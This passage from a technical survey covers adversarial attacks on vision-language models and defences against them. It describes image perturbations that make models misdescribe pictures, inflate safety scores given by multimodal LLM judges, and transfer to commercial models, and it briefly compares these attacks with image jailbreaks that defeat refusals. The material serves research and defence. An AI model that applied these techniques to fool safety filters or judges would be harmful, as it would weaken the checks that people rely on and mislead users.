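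For question answering, they attacked the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge and a model that assembles a different network for each type of question. The attacker alters only the picture, to make the model give a chosen answer from its list. The attack succeeded 94 to 96% of the time on both models across 30,000 combinations of picture, question and chosen answer. It always succeeded on 100 combinations that they picked by hand so that the wrong answer was plausible. The attack could change pixel values by an average of up to 20 levels out of 255, which is more than later work usually allows.

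Weighting parts of the image did not protect the models, because the attack changed the weights too. In one example, both models had given the most weight to a stop sign. After the attack, they gave the most weight to a nearby street sign and answered that it was a one-way sign.

The question limited the attack much more. When the chosen answer belonged to a different type of question, such as a colour in reply to "how many", the success rate fell to 7.8% on one model and 4.6% on the other. Both models had learned which answers go with which questions, and changing the picture could not easily override this. In a further test with ten question-answer pairs, the attack worked on all 5,000 pictures for nine of the pairs and on none for the tenth, so the choice of picture hardly mattered. For the red bus from the first section, an attacker could expect to make the model answer "blue" but not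 "seven". This limit does little to protect the user, since a plausible wrong answer does more harm than an absurd one.

### Attacking the embedding itself

Each of these attacks needs a chosen output for a particular task. Attacks on CLIP-style encoders can be more general, because the loss can be a distance between embeddings. The untargeted form, which Zhang, Yi and Sang used on CLIP, needs no label, caption or question.

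The targeted form moves the picture's embedding towards a text of the attacker's choice. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, call the result an adversarial illusion, since a person still sees the original picture while the encoder places it next to an unrelated text. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity:

$$L=1-\cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),\,E_t(y)\big)$$

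where $E_i$ and $E_t$ are the two encoders, as before, and $y$ is the chosen text. They minimised it with 7,500 steps of PGD on two extensions of CLIP, ImageBind and AudioCLIP. Each of 100 ImageNet pictures got a random wrong label as its target.

| Pixel budget | ImageBind: similarity to target | ImageBind: classified as target | AudioCLIP: similarity to target | AudioCLIP: classified as target |
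|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

For comparison, the average similarity between a picture and its true label was 0.29 in ImageBind and 0.14 in AudioCLIP. Changing each colour value by one level therefore brought a picture about twice as close to a false label as pictures normally are to their true ones. Contrastive training helps explain this, because it rewards a model for ranking the right caption above the others in the batch. A similarity of 0.29 is enough for that if the others score 0.09. Almost no unaltered pictures reach much higher similarities, but an attacker can change a picture so that it does.

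An illusion misleads any system that relies on the encoder, including systems unknown to the attacker. Zhang, Jha and colleagues gave the altered pictures' ImageBind embeddings to an image generator that they had not used in the attack. At a budget of 16/255, a separate classifier assigned 64% of the generated images to the attacker's label. By comparison, only 42% of the images generated from unaltered pictures got the correct label. When the same classifier was applied directly to the altered pictures, it gave 77% of them their original label and none of them the attacker's. The perturbation exploited ImageBind's encoder and had little effect on other networks, although later work found ways to make such changes transfer.

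The same attack can fool a classifier but not an image generator. In another experiment, attackers who could only query the encoder reached a similarity of just 0.26, which fooled zero-shot classification 98% of the time but almost never made the image generator produce the false content. With more queries, the similarity rose to 0.37 and the generator produced it in 38% of cases. Classification fails whenever the false label ranks first, whereas the generator has to build a picture from the embedding.

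Small perturbations are also fragile. JPEG compression before encoding cut the success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. But when the attackers included an approximation of JPEG in their gradient calculation, success against the protected encoders rose to 88% and 94% respectively. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate defence that rebuilds the picture several times with a generative model and combines the results. This reduced the success of illusions on ImageBind to nearly zero.

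### From the encoder into the language model

If an attack changes the embeddings from LLaVA's encoder by $\Delta Z$, the connector $W$ changes the language model's input by $W\Delta Z$, and the language model has no other source of information about the image to check this against. If the changed embeddings resemble those of a blue tram, the model can write a fluent and confident description of a blue tram. Jain and colleagues describe this as inheritance, in which the encoder keeps the weaknesses from its earlier training and its errors spread to everything downstream.

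Zhang, Jha and colleagues observed this in PandaGPT, a language model that takes ImageBind embeddings as input. They altered thermal images of street scenes to match the text "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT what was in them. About two-thirds of the replies described something unsafe, compared with none for the unaltered images.

However, an illusion is designed to move the single embedding of the whole image, while LLaVA uses many embeddings, one for each part of the image. Moving the first does not guarantee control over the others, much as control over a class label did not give control over a caption. An attacker with access to the entire model can avoid this problem by computing the gradient from the reply back to the image, using the loss that Show-and-Fool applied to captions. The attacker can then choose any target text, even text that the model would normally refuse to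 produce, which a later section discusses.

Researchers began measuring the robustness of multimodal LLMs soon after the models appeared. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model that writes captions and answers questions. A budget of 1/255 was enough to control its captions. They were mainly concerned about honest users, who might trust false information or follow a malicious link in a caption because the model is usually reliable. Tests from 2024, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) summarises, applied PGD to LLaVA and other open models. Neither a higher image resolution nor a larger language model made them more robust. This would be expected if the error arises in the encoder, since a larger language model still works from the wrong embeddings.

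### Recent attacks on captioners and driving models

Captioners without a large language model remain vulnerable. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacked the captioner BLIP, which cuts each picture into squares, as ALBEF does. The perturbation is universal: the attacker computes it once, here from 20 pictures, and can add it to any other. Changing seven squares, about 1.2% of the picture, made BLIP write a caption with the chosen word 94 to 96% of the time on average. For harmless words, the average success rate was 52% with three squares and 84% with five.

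Parekh altered the squares to which the model gave the most attention weight. The budget limits how many squares are altered but not how much each one changes, so the altered squares can be plainly visible. The success rates come from 50 test pictures and one model, with full access to its weights, so they are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a captioner whose weights are secret.

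In a more practical setting, 54 teams in a 2026 competition attacked models that answer questions about traffic from six camera views (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*). The teams could alter the images and append text to the questions. They scored higher the more wrong the answers were and lower the more they damaged the images, and the organisers multiplied the score by 0.99 for every added character. The best score was 56.81 out of 100 in the first phase, against a known model, and 76.63 in the second, which used new scenes and added a hidden model.

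Several of the leading teams changed only the images. The scoring rule encouraged this, because a team lost about 40% of the points for adding just 50 characters to a question. The result therefore doesn't show that images are inherently more vulnerable than text. Not all the changes would fit within a small pixel budget. The winning team blurred parts of the images and added written characters, which is closer to an attack with misleading words than to PGD. The teams also had to submit JPEG files, so their changes had to survive the compression that had stopped the simplest illusions from working.

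### Multimodal LLMs as judges

Developers increasingly use multimodal LLMs to score images, for instance to rank image generators or filter unsafe pictures. This gives people who submit images a reason to alter them. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that raise the score at a budget of 8/255.

VQAScore, a common scoring method, is the probability that the judge answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what a given text describes. The attack by Wang and colleagues breaks the text into simple questions about objects and their attributes, then uses 100 steps of PGD to raise the probability of "Yes" to each. A second term in the loss moves the judge's internal state towards its average state for high-scoring pictures. On 750 generated images, the attack raised the average VQAScore of a LLaVA-1.5 judge from 63.0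 to 98.6. Random noise left it roughly unchanged, at 62.5.

The attack maximises the same kind of probability that VQAScore measures, which explains part of this rise. When the LLaVA judge had to write out a rating instead, the averages rose by only 0.7 to 4.0 points on three prompts. With a judge based on Qwen2.5-VL, they rose by 11 to 13 points on the same prompts. One of this judge's safety ratings for unsafe pictures rose from 27.9 to 83.3, where 100 means safe.

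Wang and colleagues also tried older attacks that compute the perturbation on CLIP-style models and target only embeddings. The attack that matches the image to a text changed each judge's VQAScore by less than a point, although it raised two of the LLaVA judge's safety scores by about 12 points. An attack through the whole language model, which maximised the probability of the description, raised the LLaVA judge's VQAScore by 17 points. Access to a public encoder can still help an attacker, but in these tests it helped much less than access to the complete judge.

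The evidence on closed models is weaker still. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 pictures that they had altered for Qwen2.5-VL, its average scores on the three rating prompts rose by 0.22, 0.70 and 0.02 points out of 100. They describe the result as successful deception, but such small increases would hardly matter to anyone relying on the scores.

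## Coordinated changes to image and text, and transfer between models

An attacker who can change both the picture and the text usually does more damage than one who can change only the picture, but not always. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ALBEF, the fused model from the first section, has to judge whether a sentence follows from a picture. Changing the picture alone turned its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". When they also changed the sentence, without taking the picture into account, the attack failed.

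For example, suppose an attacker moves the embedding of the red bus photograph towards "tram" and separately replaces "bus" with "tram" in the caption. Either change alone would break the match between picture and caption, but both together restore it.

### Why separate changes can cancel out

In a fused model, each change moves the fused embedding some distance in some direction. If the image change moves it by $\delta_i$ and the text change by $\delta_t$, with an angle $\beta$ between them, the combined movement has the length

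$$\|\delta_i+\delta_t\|=\sqrt{\|\delta_i\|^2+\|\delta_t\|^2+2\,\|\delta_i\|\,\|\delta_t\|\cos\beta}$$

If an image change has length 4 and a text change has length 3, their combined length is 7 when they point the same way and 5 when they are at a right angle. At 120 degrees it is only 3.6, less than the image change alone. Changes don't add this neatly in real networks, but on the entailment task Zhang and colleagues measured angles from 0 to 180 degrees between separately computed changes.

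An aligned model such as CLIP embeds a picture and its caption separately, and the two embeddings start close together. The attacker wants to drive them apart, so changing both the picture and the caption works worst when the two embeddings move in the same direction.

Co-Attack, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, avoids the problem by changing the text first and then computing an image change that works with the altered text. The text comes first because it is harder to control. A word can only be swapped for another word, whereas pixel values can be adjusted in small steps along a gradient. The attacker therefore tries a short list of replacements suggested by BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest.

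For a fused model, write $e(x_i,x_t)$ for the fused embedding of image $x_i$ and text $x_t$, and mark altered inputs with a prime. With the altered text $x_t'$ fixed, the attacker looks for the image that gives

$$\max_{x_i'}\; D\big(e(x_i',x_t'),\,e(x_i,x_t')\big)+\alpha\,D\big(e(x_i',x_t'),\,e(x_i,x_t)\big)$$

where $D$ is a measure of the difference between two embeddings (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The first term rewards an image change that has a large effect given the new text. The second rewards distance from the original, unaltered pair, which is the length of the combined movement above. For an aligned model the objective becomes

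$$\max_{x_i'}\; D\big(E_i(x_i'),\,E_i(x_i)\big)+\alpha\,D\big(E_i(x_i'),\,E_t(x_t')\big)$$

so the image moves away from its own starting point and from the altered caption. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3 in both cases, and any value from 1 to 5 gave similar results. With Co-Attack, most of the angles in the fused model fell below 90 degrees.

### How much coordination adds

The experiments used ten steps of PGD and kept to the budgets from the first section, 2/255 for the image and one word for the text. In one test, ALBEF had to find the right caption for each of 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K, which has five captions per photograph. Attacks on the full embeddings from the separate encoders succeeded 7.3% of the time when they changed only the text, 59.2% when they changed only the image, and 66.4% when they changed both.

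The 66.4% success rate is for uncoordinated changes to the image and text. It is higher than the 62% or so expected if the two attacks succeeded independently, so cases in which the changes happened to reinforce each other made up for any in which they cancelled out. Co-Attack reached 70.6%.

The entailment task gives clearer evidence. Attacking the image alone succeeded 77.3% of the time on ALBEF and 72.5% on TCL, the other fused model. Adding an uncoordinated text change lowered these rates to 70.6% and 66.5%. Co-Attack's rates were 79.3% and 76.4%, well above the uncoordinated version but only two to four points above the image attack alone. For ALBEF, then, much of the benefit of coordination is that it stops the text change from weakening the image attack.

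The gain was larger on CLIP, where Co-Attack kept the right captions out of the top ten for 74.9% of the pictures, compared with 52.9% for uncoordinated changes. On MSCOCO, a larger set of captioned photographs, however, uncoordinated changes did slightly better against ALBEF's first-ranked caption, with 60.5% compared with 58.8% for Co-Attack.

A later method, from Guan, Ding and colleagues' *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (2024), coordinates the two changes by using the model's attention. It finds which words contribute most to an answer given the picture, and which parts of the picture contribute most given the words, then concentrates the changes there. Guan, Ding and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its resistance. Like Co-Attack, their method requires access to the attacked model's weights.

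### Which changes travel to another model

An attacker without those weights needs a transfer attack, which is computed on a similar public model called the surrogate. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by using Co-Attack to alter images and captions on ALBEF, then giving them to TCL and CLIP. TCL is the easier target, since it has the same architecture as ALBEF and differs only in its training objectives. The table gives success rates for the first-ranked caption on Flickr30K. The CLIP column is for the version with a vision transformer.

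| Changed input | On ALBEF itself | On TCL | On CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 9.2% | 9.4% | 21.0% |
| Image only | 75.5% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| Both | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% |

The image change causes nearly all the damage on ALBEF, the model the attack was computed for, but very little on the other models. The text change has a weak effect on ALBEF, but it is at least as effective on TCL and more than twice as effective on CLIP. An attacker could achieve nearly all of the 23.6% on CLIP by changing only the text.

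Word changes probably transfer better than pixel changes because they depend less on a particular model's weights. Ten steps of PGD fit tiny pixel changes to the exact weights of one encoder, which other encoders don't share, while a replaced word is a different word for every model. The replacement may also make the caption a worse description of the picture, in which case a lower ranking is partly correct. Results on CLIP support this explanation, because word changes computed on CLIP itself succeeded 28.3% of the time, not much more often than those computed on ALBEF. Lu and colleagues did not include random word replacement among the five attacks they compared, so it is hard to tell how much of the text result depends on using a surrogate model.

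They also had to shrink the pictures from 384 to 224 pixels a side for CLIP, which may have blurred the perturbation. But that can't be the main explanation, because the perturbation worked even less well on TCL, which takes pictures at the original size.

Coordination made transfer from ALBEF worse in this experiment. Changes computed separately for image and text succeeded less often than coordinated ones on ALBEF itself (65.7%), but more often on TCL (17.6%) and CLIP (31.2%). Co-Attack chooses a text change to suit ALBEF's fused embedding and fits the image change to that text, so both are more closely tied to ALBEF. The effect depends on the surrogate, since Co-Attack did slightly better than separate changes when transferring from TCL to ALBEF.

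### More captions and more image sizes

Lu and colleagues found that many of the altered pictures failed on other models because they had moved away from only one caption. A Flickr30K picture has five captions, which might separately mention the bus, the street and the people waiting. Of the pictures that Co-Attack had separated from all their captions on ALBEF, about half matched one of the other captions again on TCL. The captions that the attacker had not used were still fairly close to the picture, so a slightly different embedding space was enough to rank one of them first again.

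Their Set-level Guidance Attack therefore uses all the captions at once. It first changes each caption to move it away from the picture. It then changes the picture to move it away from every altered caption, at several sizes:

$$\min_{x_i'}\;\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{s\in S}\cos\big(E_t(x_{t,k}'),\,E_i(g(x_i',s))\big)$$

Here $x_{t,k}'$ is the $k$-th altered caption, $M$ is the number of captions (about five), and $g(x_i',s)$ is the picture resized by the factor $s$, which runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Resizing serves a similar purpose to the extra captions. A pixel pattern that works only at one size probably depends on details of one encoder, and averaging over sizes favours patterns that depend on them less. Finally, the attack changes the caption once more to move it away from the altered picture.

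With the same budgets as before, the success rate on TCL rose from 15.2% to 45.4%. Both additions contributed, since the rate was only 34% with a single image size and 40% with a single caption. Two captions did nearly as well as five, and three image sizes did nearly as well as five, while seven sizes did slightly worse.

The method helps image changes transfer, but mainly between closely related models. When only the image was changed, success rose from 4.6% to 21.2% on TCL, but only from 7.2% to 10.9% on CLIP. The full attack reached 33.4% from ALBEF to CLIP, barely above the 31.2% for separate changes to image and text, and 13.4% from CLIP to ALBEF. Images altered using ALBEF to disrupt caption search also made the captions that BLIP wrote somewhat worse, lowering their quality from 133 to 116 on the standard CIDEr score.

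### From a public model to its fine-tuned versions

Attacks transfer more easily when the target model is derived from the surrogate. Developers often download a public pretrained model and fine-tune it, training it further on their own data for one task. In *VLATTACK*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who has the public model but not the fine-tuned weights. Fine-tuning updates every weight and often replaces the last layer, so the attacker can't aim at a particular answer. But because the new weights start from the public ones, the intermediate layers may still process a picture in a similar way.

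VLAttack first alters the picture to lower the cosine similarity between its embeddings and those of the original at every block of a public model, both in the image encoder and in the network that combines image and text. This needs no label and no knowledge of the task. The attacker then sends the altered picture to a model fine-tuned from the public one. If the answer does not change, the attacker restores the original picture and tries replacing one word in the text. If that also fails, the attacker combines the two methods, taking the altered texts in turn and adjusting the altered picture further for each one.

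The image budget was 16/255 on most tasks, eight times Co-Attack's. On questions that the fine-tuned models had answered correctly, the success rates were:

| Fine-tuned model | Image only | Text only | Co-Attack | VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 65.2% | 17.2% | 35.1% | 78.1% |
| BLIP | 25.0% | 21.0% | 14.2% | 48.8% |
| OFA | 54.1% | 10.2% | 51.2% | 78.8% |

Here, unlike in the transfer from ALBEF to CLIP, the image change is stronger than the text change, as expected if fine-tuning preserves much of the encoder's behaviour. However, these figures do not measure pure transfer, because the attacker queries the target after each attempt and stops at the first success. This gives an advantage to methods that make more attempts.

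Automatic counts of successful attacks also overstate the harm. They count an attack as successful whenever the model's answer differs from the most common human answer, although a question about a photograph often has more than one acceptable answer. When Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge ViLT's answers to 650 attacked questions, the workers called 287 (44%) definitely wrong and 307 (47%) definitely correct.

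### Commercial multimodal LLMs

The developers of commercial multimodal LLMs do not publish the models' weights and may not reveal which image encoder they use. The results from ALBEF and CLIP suggest that small image changes computed on public encoders should rarely work on these models, and early attempts were consistent with this. In later tests, AttackVLM, a 2023 method that uses a single CLIP-style encoder as its surrogate, made GPT-4o describe the attacker's chosen content only 2% of the time.

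Those tests come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, whose method, M-Attack, succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o. The attacker picks a target picture, such as a child eating cake, and alters another picture to make the model describe it as if it were the target. M-Attack takes 300 small steps within a budget of 16/255. At each step it crops a random part of the altered picture, enlarges the crop to full size, and moves the crop's embedding towards the target's in three CLIP encoders at once.

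Cropping serves much the same purpose as the extra captions and image sizes in the Set-level Guidance Attack. Without cropping, the altered picture matched the target most closely on the surrogate models but transferred worst to other models. With cropping, every large region of the picture has to match the target on its own, and the perturbation begins to show recognisable shapes. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

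The "over 90%" in the paper's title applies only to OpenAI's models. The success rate was 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, the rate was still 82% on GPT-4o, but 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude. At 4/255, it was 26% on GPT-4o. The criterion is also lenient, since an attack counts as successful if the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture have a similarity score above 0.3. Only 13% of GPT-4o's descriptions contained all the keywords people had assigned to the target.

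Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. OpenAI's o1 was fooled 94% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fooled about as often with extended reasoning as without it. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning happens in text, after the encoder has processed the picture.

### Why attacks on refusals gave a different result

These results seem to contradict *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024), which found that images optimised to overcome refusals rarely worked on models other than the ones they were optimised on.

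The difference in goals probably explains much of the conflict. To make a model misdescribe a picture, an attacker only has to make the encoder represent it as something else. Encoders trained on captioned photographs from the web detect largely the same features in, for example, pictures of a child with a cake, so a change that adds those features to another picture has a fair chance of working on an unknown encoder. Whether a model refuses a request, by contrast, depends on the safety training of the language model, which differs between developers, so there may be no direction in the encoder's embedding space that makes every model comply.

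The surrogates also differed, since Li and colleagues used only image encoders and Schaeffer and colleagues used complete multimodal LLMs. A perturbation computed through a complete multimodal LLM can exploit peculiarities of the connector and the language model's weights as well as those of the encoder, so it has more ways to become specific to one model. The experiments on multimodal judges in the previous section are consistent with this, since pictures altered on one complete judge barely raised GPT-5's scores. None of these studies varies the goal while keeping the surrogate and the budget fixed, so the contribution of each factor is uncertain.

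### Results from 2026

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, repeated M-Attack on newer commercial models and compared it with their own method, VISTA. Each rate comes from 100 image pairs, with the same budget of 16/255 and the same lenient criterion. The first row gives the 2025 results for comparison.

| Attack | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
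| M-Attack, 2025 | GPT-4o: 95% | Gemini 2.0: 78% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 29% |
| M-Attack, 2026 | GPT-5: 96% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 81% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 9% |
| VISTA, target not queried | GPT-5: 93% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 81% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 64% |
| VISTA, target queried | GPT-5: 97% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 85% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 70% |

An attack published in early 2025 worked as well on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o. On Claude, a different attack raised the success rate from 9% to 64% without querying the model.

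VISTA differs from M-Attack mainly in how it distributes pixel changes across the picture. It covers parts of the picture in turn and asks a multimodal LLM to describe what is left. The parts whose absence changes the description most get the largest pixel changes. The open model Qwen3-VL writes the descriptions in the version that doesn't query the target, while in the other version the target writes them, which takes 121 queries per picture. The pixel changes still come from gradients on public encoders, of which VISTA uses eight. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the step that finds the important parts, the success rate on Claude fell from 70% to 19%, but on GPT-5 only from 97% to 91%. Apparently the public encoders and Claude rely on different parts of a picture, while for GPT-5 the difference hardly matters.

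A shared encoder does not explain all of this. VISTA without queries succeeded 81% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder of a kind also used as a surrogate, and 53% of the time on a small version of Qwen2.5-VL. Both rates are below the 93% on GPT-5. Perhaps a stronger model detects more of the faint target features and describes them in more detail, which would make it easier to mislead in this way.

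The driving competition from the previous section also tested transfer. In its second phase, half of the score came from the hidden model, a multimodal LLM for driving called Dolphins. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team that had led the first phase finished fifth. Another team rose from eighteenth place to second after switching to image changes designed for transfer and adding text only to certain types of question. The scenes also changed between phases, which may account for part of the change in rankings.

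## Training on perturbed inputs

Most of the attacks so far exploit an image encoder whose embeddings move a long way when the pixels change slightly. Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness from the weights themselves. The developer attacks the model throughout training and adjusts it to answer correctly anyway. In the form that Madry and colleagues gave it, training looks for the weights that do best against the worst permitted perturbation:

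$$\min_\theta\;\sum_j\;\max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x_j+\delta_j;\theta),\,y_j\big)$$

The inner maximum is what the attacker tries to find. Nobody can find it exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of PGD. They then seek the outer minimum by ordinary training on the resulting images.

Training on perturbed inputs takes a lot of computation because each weight update changes the model, so the developer has to compute new perturbations for every batch. A PGD step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step, so using ten per batch makes training about eleven times as slow in principle. *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* (Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen, 2024) reports that a training step on CLIP took 1.1 seconds without an attack and 8 to 10 seconds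 with ten PGD steps.

Training on perturbed inputs also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. A model that must give the same answer for every version of a picture within the perturbation budget can't rely on faint patterns that an attacker could erase, even if those patterns predict the right answer well on unaltered pictures.

### VILLA: perturbing embeddings to gain accuracy

*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced VILLA, the first large application of this training to image-text models. VILLA was intended mainly to make models more accurate on ordinary inputs. Its main test model, UNITER, takes box embeddings from an object detector, like the question-answering models of 2017. VILLA perturbs these embeddings and the word embeddings, not the pixels or words themselves. Unlike a word, an embedding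 can shift a little in any direction.

With $u$ for the box embeddings and $w$ for the word embeddings, the loss is

$$L(u,w)+\max_{\|\delta_u\|\le\varepsilon}L(u+\delta_u,\,w)+\max_{\|\delta_w\|\le\varepsilon}L(u,\,w+\delta_w)+\alpha R$$

where $L$ is the usual loss for the task, so VILLA needs whatever labels the task needs. The term $R$ penalises any change in the model's predicted probabilities under the perturbations. VILLA perturbs one modality at a time.

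On the standard question-answering benchmark, VILLA raised the larger UNITER's clean accuracy from 74.0% to 74.9%, because the loss keeps a term for clean inputs and the perturbations mainly reduce overfitting. The gain is little evidence of security, since attackers change pixels, and a small pixel change may move the detector's embeddings much further than VILLA's limit on perturbations allows.

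### TeCoA: staying near the right caption

Ordinary adversarial training works poorly for CLIP. It usually adds a classification layer to the image encoder and trains on numbered labels, leaving out the text encoder. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, explains that the image embeddings then lose the match with the text embeddings that zero-shot classification depends on.

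TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2022, brings the text back in. It turns the thousand ImageNet categories into captions $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and trains the image encoder $E_i$ to keep a perturbed picture closest to the caption for its true category $y$:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(E_i(x+\delta),E_t(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(E_i(x+\delta),E_t(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

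The text encoder $E_t$ stays fixed, and PGD adjusts $\delta$ to maximise this loss. TeCoA needs labelled images.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. First, it involves only the captions for ImageNet's categories, so training can distort the embeddings of other things. With a training budget of 2/255, TeCoA raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered it on a set of car models from 77.9% to 50.1%. Second, the loss uses only the angle between embeddings, so training can stretch or shrink an embedding without penalty. This would not change CLIP's own classifications, but LLaVA's connector takes the embedding without normalising its length, so the language model would receive input unlike anything in its training.

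### FARE: staying near the original embedding

The alternative that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, FARE, ignores captions and categories. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_i^0$, and trains the new one to give a perturbed picture the embedding that the original gave the clean picture:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|E_i(x+\delta)-E_i^0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

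FARE needs neither labels nor a text encoder. The permitted perturbations include zero, so a low loss also means that clean images keep nearly the same embeddings as before. A developer can therefore replace CLIP with the new encoder in a finished multimodal LLM without changing the connector or language model.

A short inequality shows why zero-shot classification survives as well. For any text $t$ and any two image embeddings $u$ and $v$,

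$$\big|\cos(u,E_t(t))-\cos(v,E_t(t))\big|\le\frac{2}{\|v\|}\,\|u-v\|$$

Suppose the original embedding $v$ of the red bus photograph has length 10, and the new encoder maps a perturbed version of the photograph to within 0.1 of $v$. Each cosine similarity then changes by at most 0.02. With the invented similarities from the first section, "bus" stays at 0.26 or above and "tram" at 0.25 or below, so the answer is still "bus".

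FARE's training also takes little compute by the standards of such models. It goes through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million pictures twice. With ten PGD steps and one weight update each time, that makes about 28 million passes through the encoder. CLIP's original training took 12.8 billion, so FARE adds about 0.2%.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods at two budgets. The zero-shot columns below are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The LLaVA columns average two captioning scores and two question-answering accuracies, so they are useful only for comparing rows.

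| Encoder and training budget | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 20.5% | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 31.9% | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 32.4% | 65.0 | 26.3 |

FARE's main advantage is on clean pictures. On attacked ones, FARE and TeCoA perform similarly, and TeCoA does better in zero-shot classification when both are trained at 2/255. Even with the most robust encoder in the table, LLaVA keeps only 40% of its clean score at 4/255. FARE also seems to preserve the original embeddings less well on pictures unlike those in ImageNet, since accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 25.4%, no better than with TeCoA.

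Protection was much stronger against attacks that try to force a chosen output. The attackers tried to make LLaVA write one of six sentences, such as false financial advice, using 10,000 attack steps on each of 25 pictures per sentence. They always succeeded with the original CLIP, but never with FARE trained at 4/255, whether the attack budget was 2/255 or 4/255. The two results are compatible because making a model write an exact sentence is much harder than making it write a worse caption.

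### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Changing the training budget is the simplest way to trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Going from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered FARE's clean zero-shot accuracy by about six points and raised its accuracy under the stronger attack by twelve. The choice of loss also affects both kinds of accuracy. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, compared methods on a smaller CLIP model at a budget of 1/255. Averaged over nine datasets, the original model had 59.6% clean accuracy and 2.4% robust accuracy, FARE had 46.6% and 17.8%, and TeCoA had 33.9% and 21.1%. On these figures, a developer who expects few attacks would prefer FARE, and even one who expects many might hesitate to choose TeCoA, which loses another 13 points of clean accuracy and gains three of robust accuracy.

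Later methods mix the two approaches. PMG-AFT trains on labels but also keeps the model's predicted probabilities near those of the original CLIP. In Fu's comparison it did slightly better than TeCoA on both counts, with 36.0% clean and 23.2% robust accuracy. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) presents a method that keeps the model's attention on the same parts of the picture before and after an attack. Its clean accuracy was 3.4 points below FARE's and its robust accuracy 23.8 points above. That is a much better exchange than TeCoA's, but the comparison is at small budgets. (Fu's table puts several defences that leave the weights alone ahead of all the retrained encoders.)

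### Training on perturbed text as well

An encoder that withstands changed pixels may still fail when the attacker also changes a word. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains both of CLIP's encoders with a method called MMCoA. One contrastive loss pulls a perturbed picture towards its clean caption, as in TeCoA, and another pulls a perturbed caption towards its clean picture. The captions come from category names, so MMCoA needs labels.

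In Zhou and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, TeCoA reached 41.5% accuracy when only the image changed, 15.8% when only the text changed and 12.0% when both did. MMCoA reached 46.6%, 41.3% and 30.0%. Its clean accuracy was 67.8%, higher than the original CLIP's 59.2%, but training on labelled ImageNet pictures would raise that figure anyway, so the result doesn't show that robustness training leaves clean accuracy intact. When they trained on a single ImageNet picture per category and tested on 15 datasets, accuracy when both image and text changed averaged 4.9%, against 4.6% for CLIP with no defence.

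It is not entirely clear what the perturbed captions teach the model. The attack mostly replaces the category name. A model should treat the captions alike if "bus" becomes "coach", but if "bus" becomes "truck" and the model still matches the caption to the bus, it has learned to overlook a real difference. In zero-shot classification, the operator also normally writes the captions, so an outsider cannot change them.

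Caption search is a more natural setting, because other people supply both the pictures and the descriptions. For this task Waseda and colleagues propose multimodal adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_j\;\max_{\delta_i,\,\delta_t}\;L\big(x_{i,j}+\delta_i,\;x_{t,j}+\delta_t\big)$$

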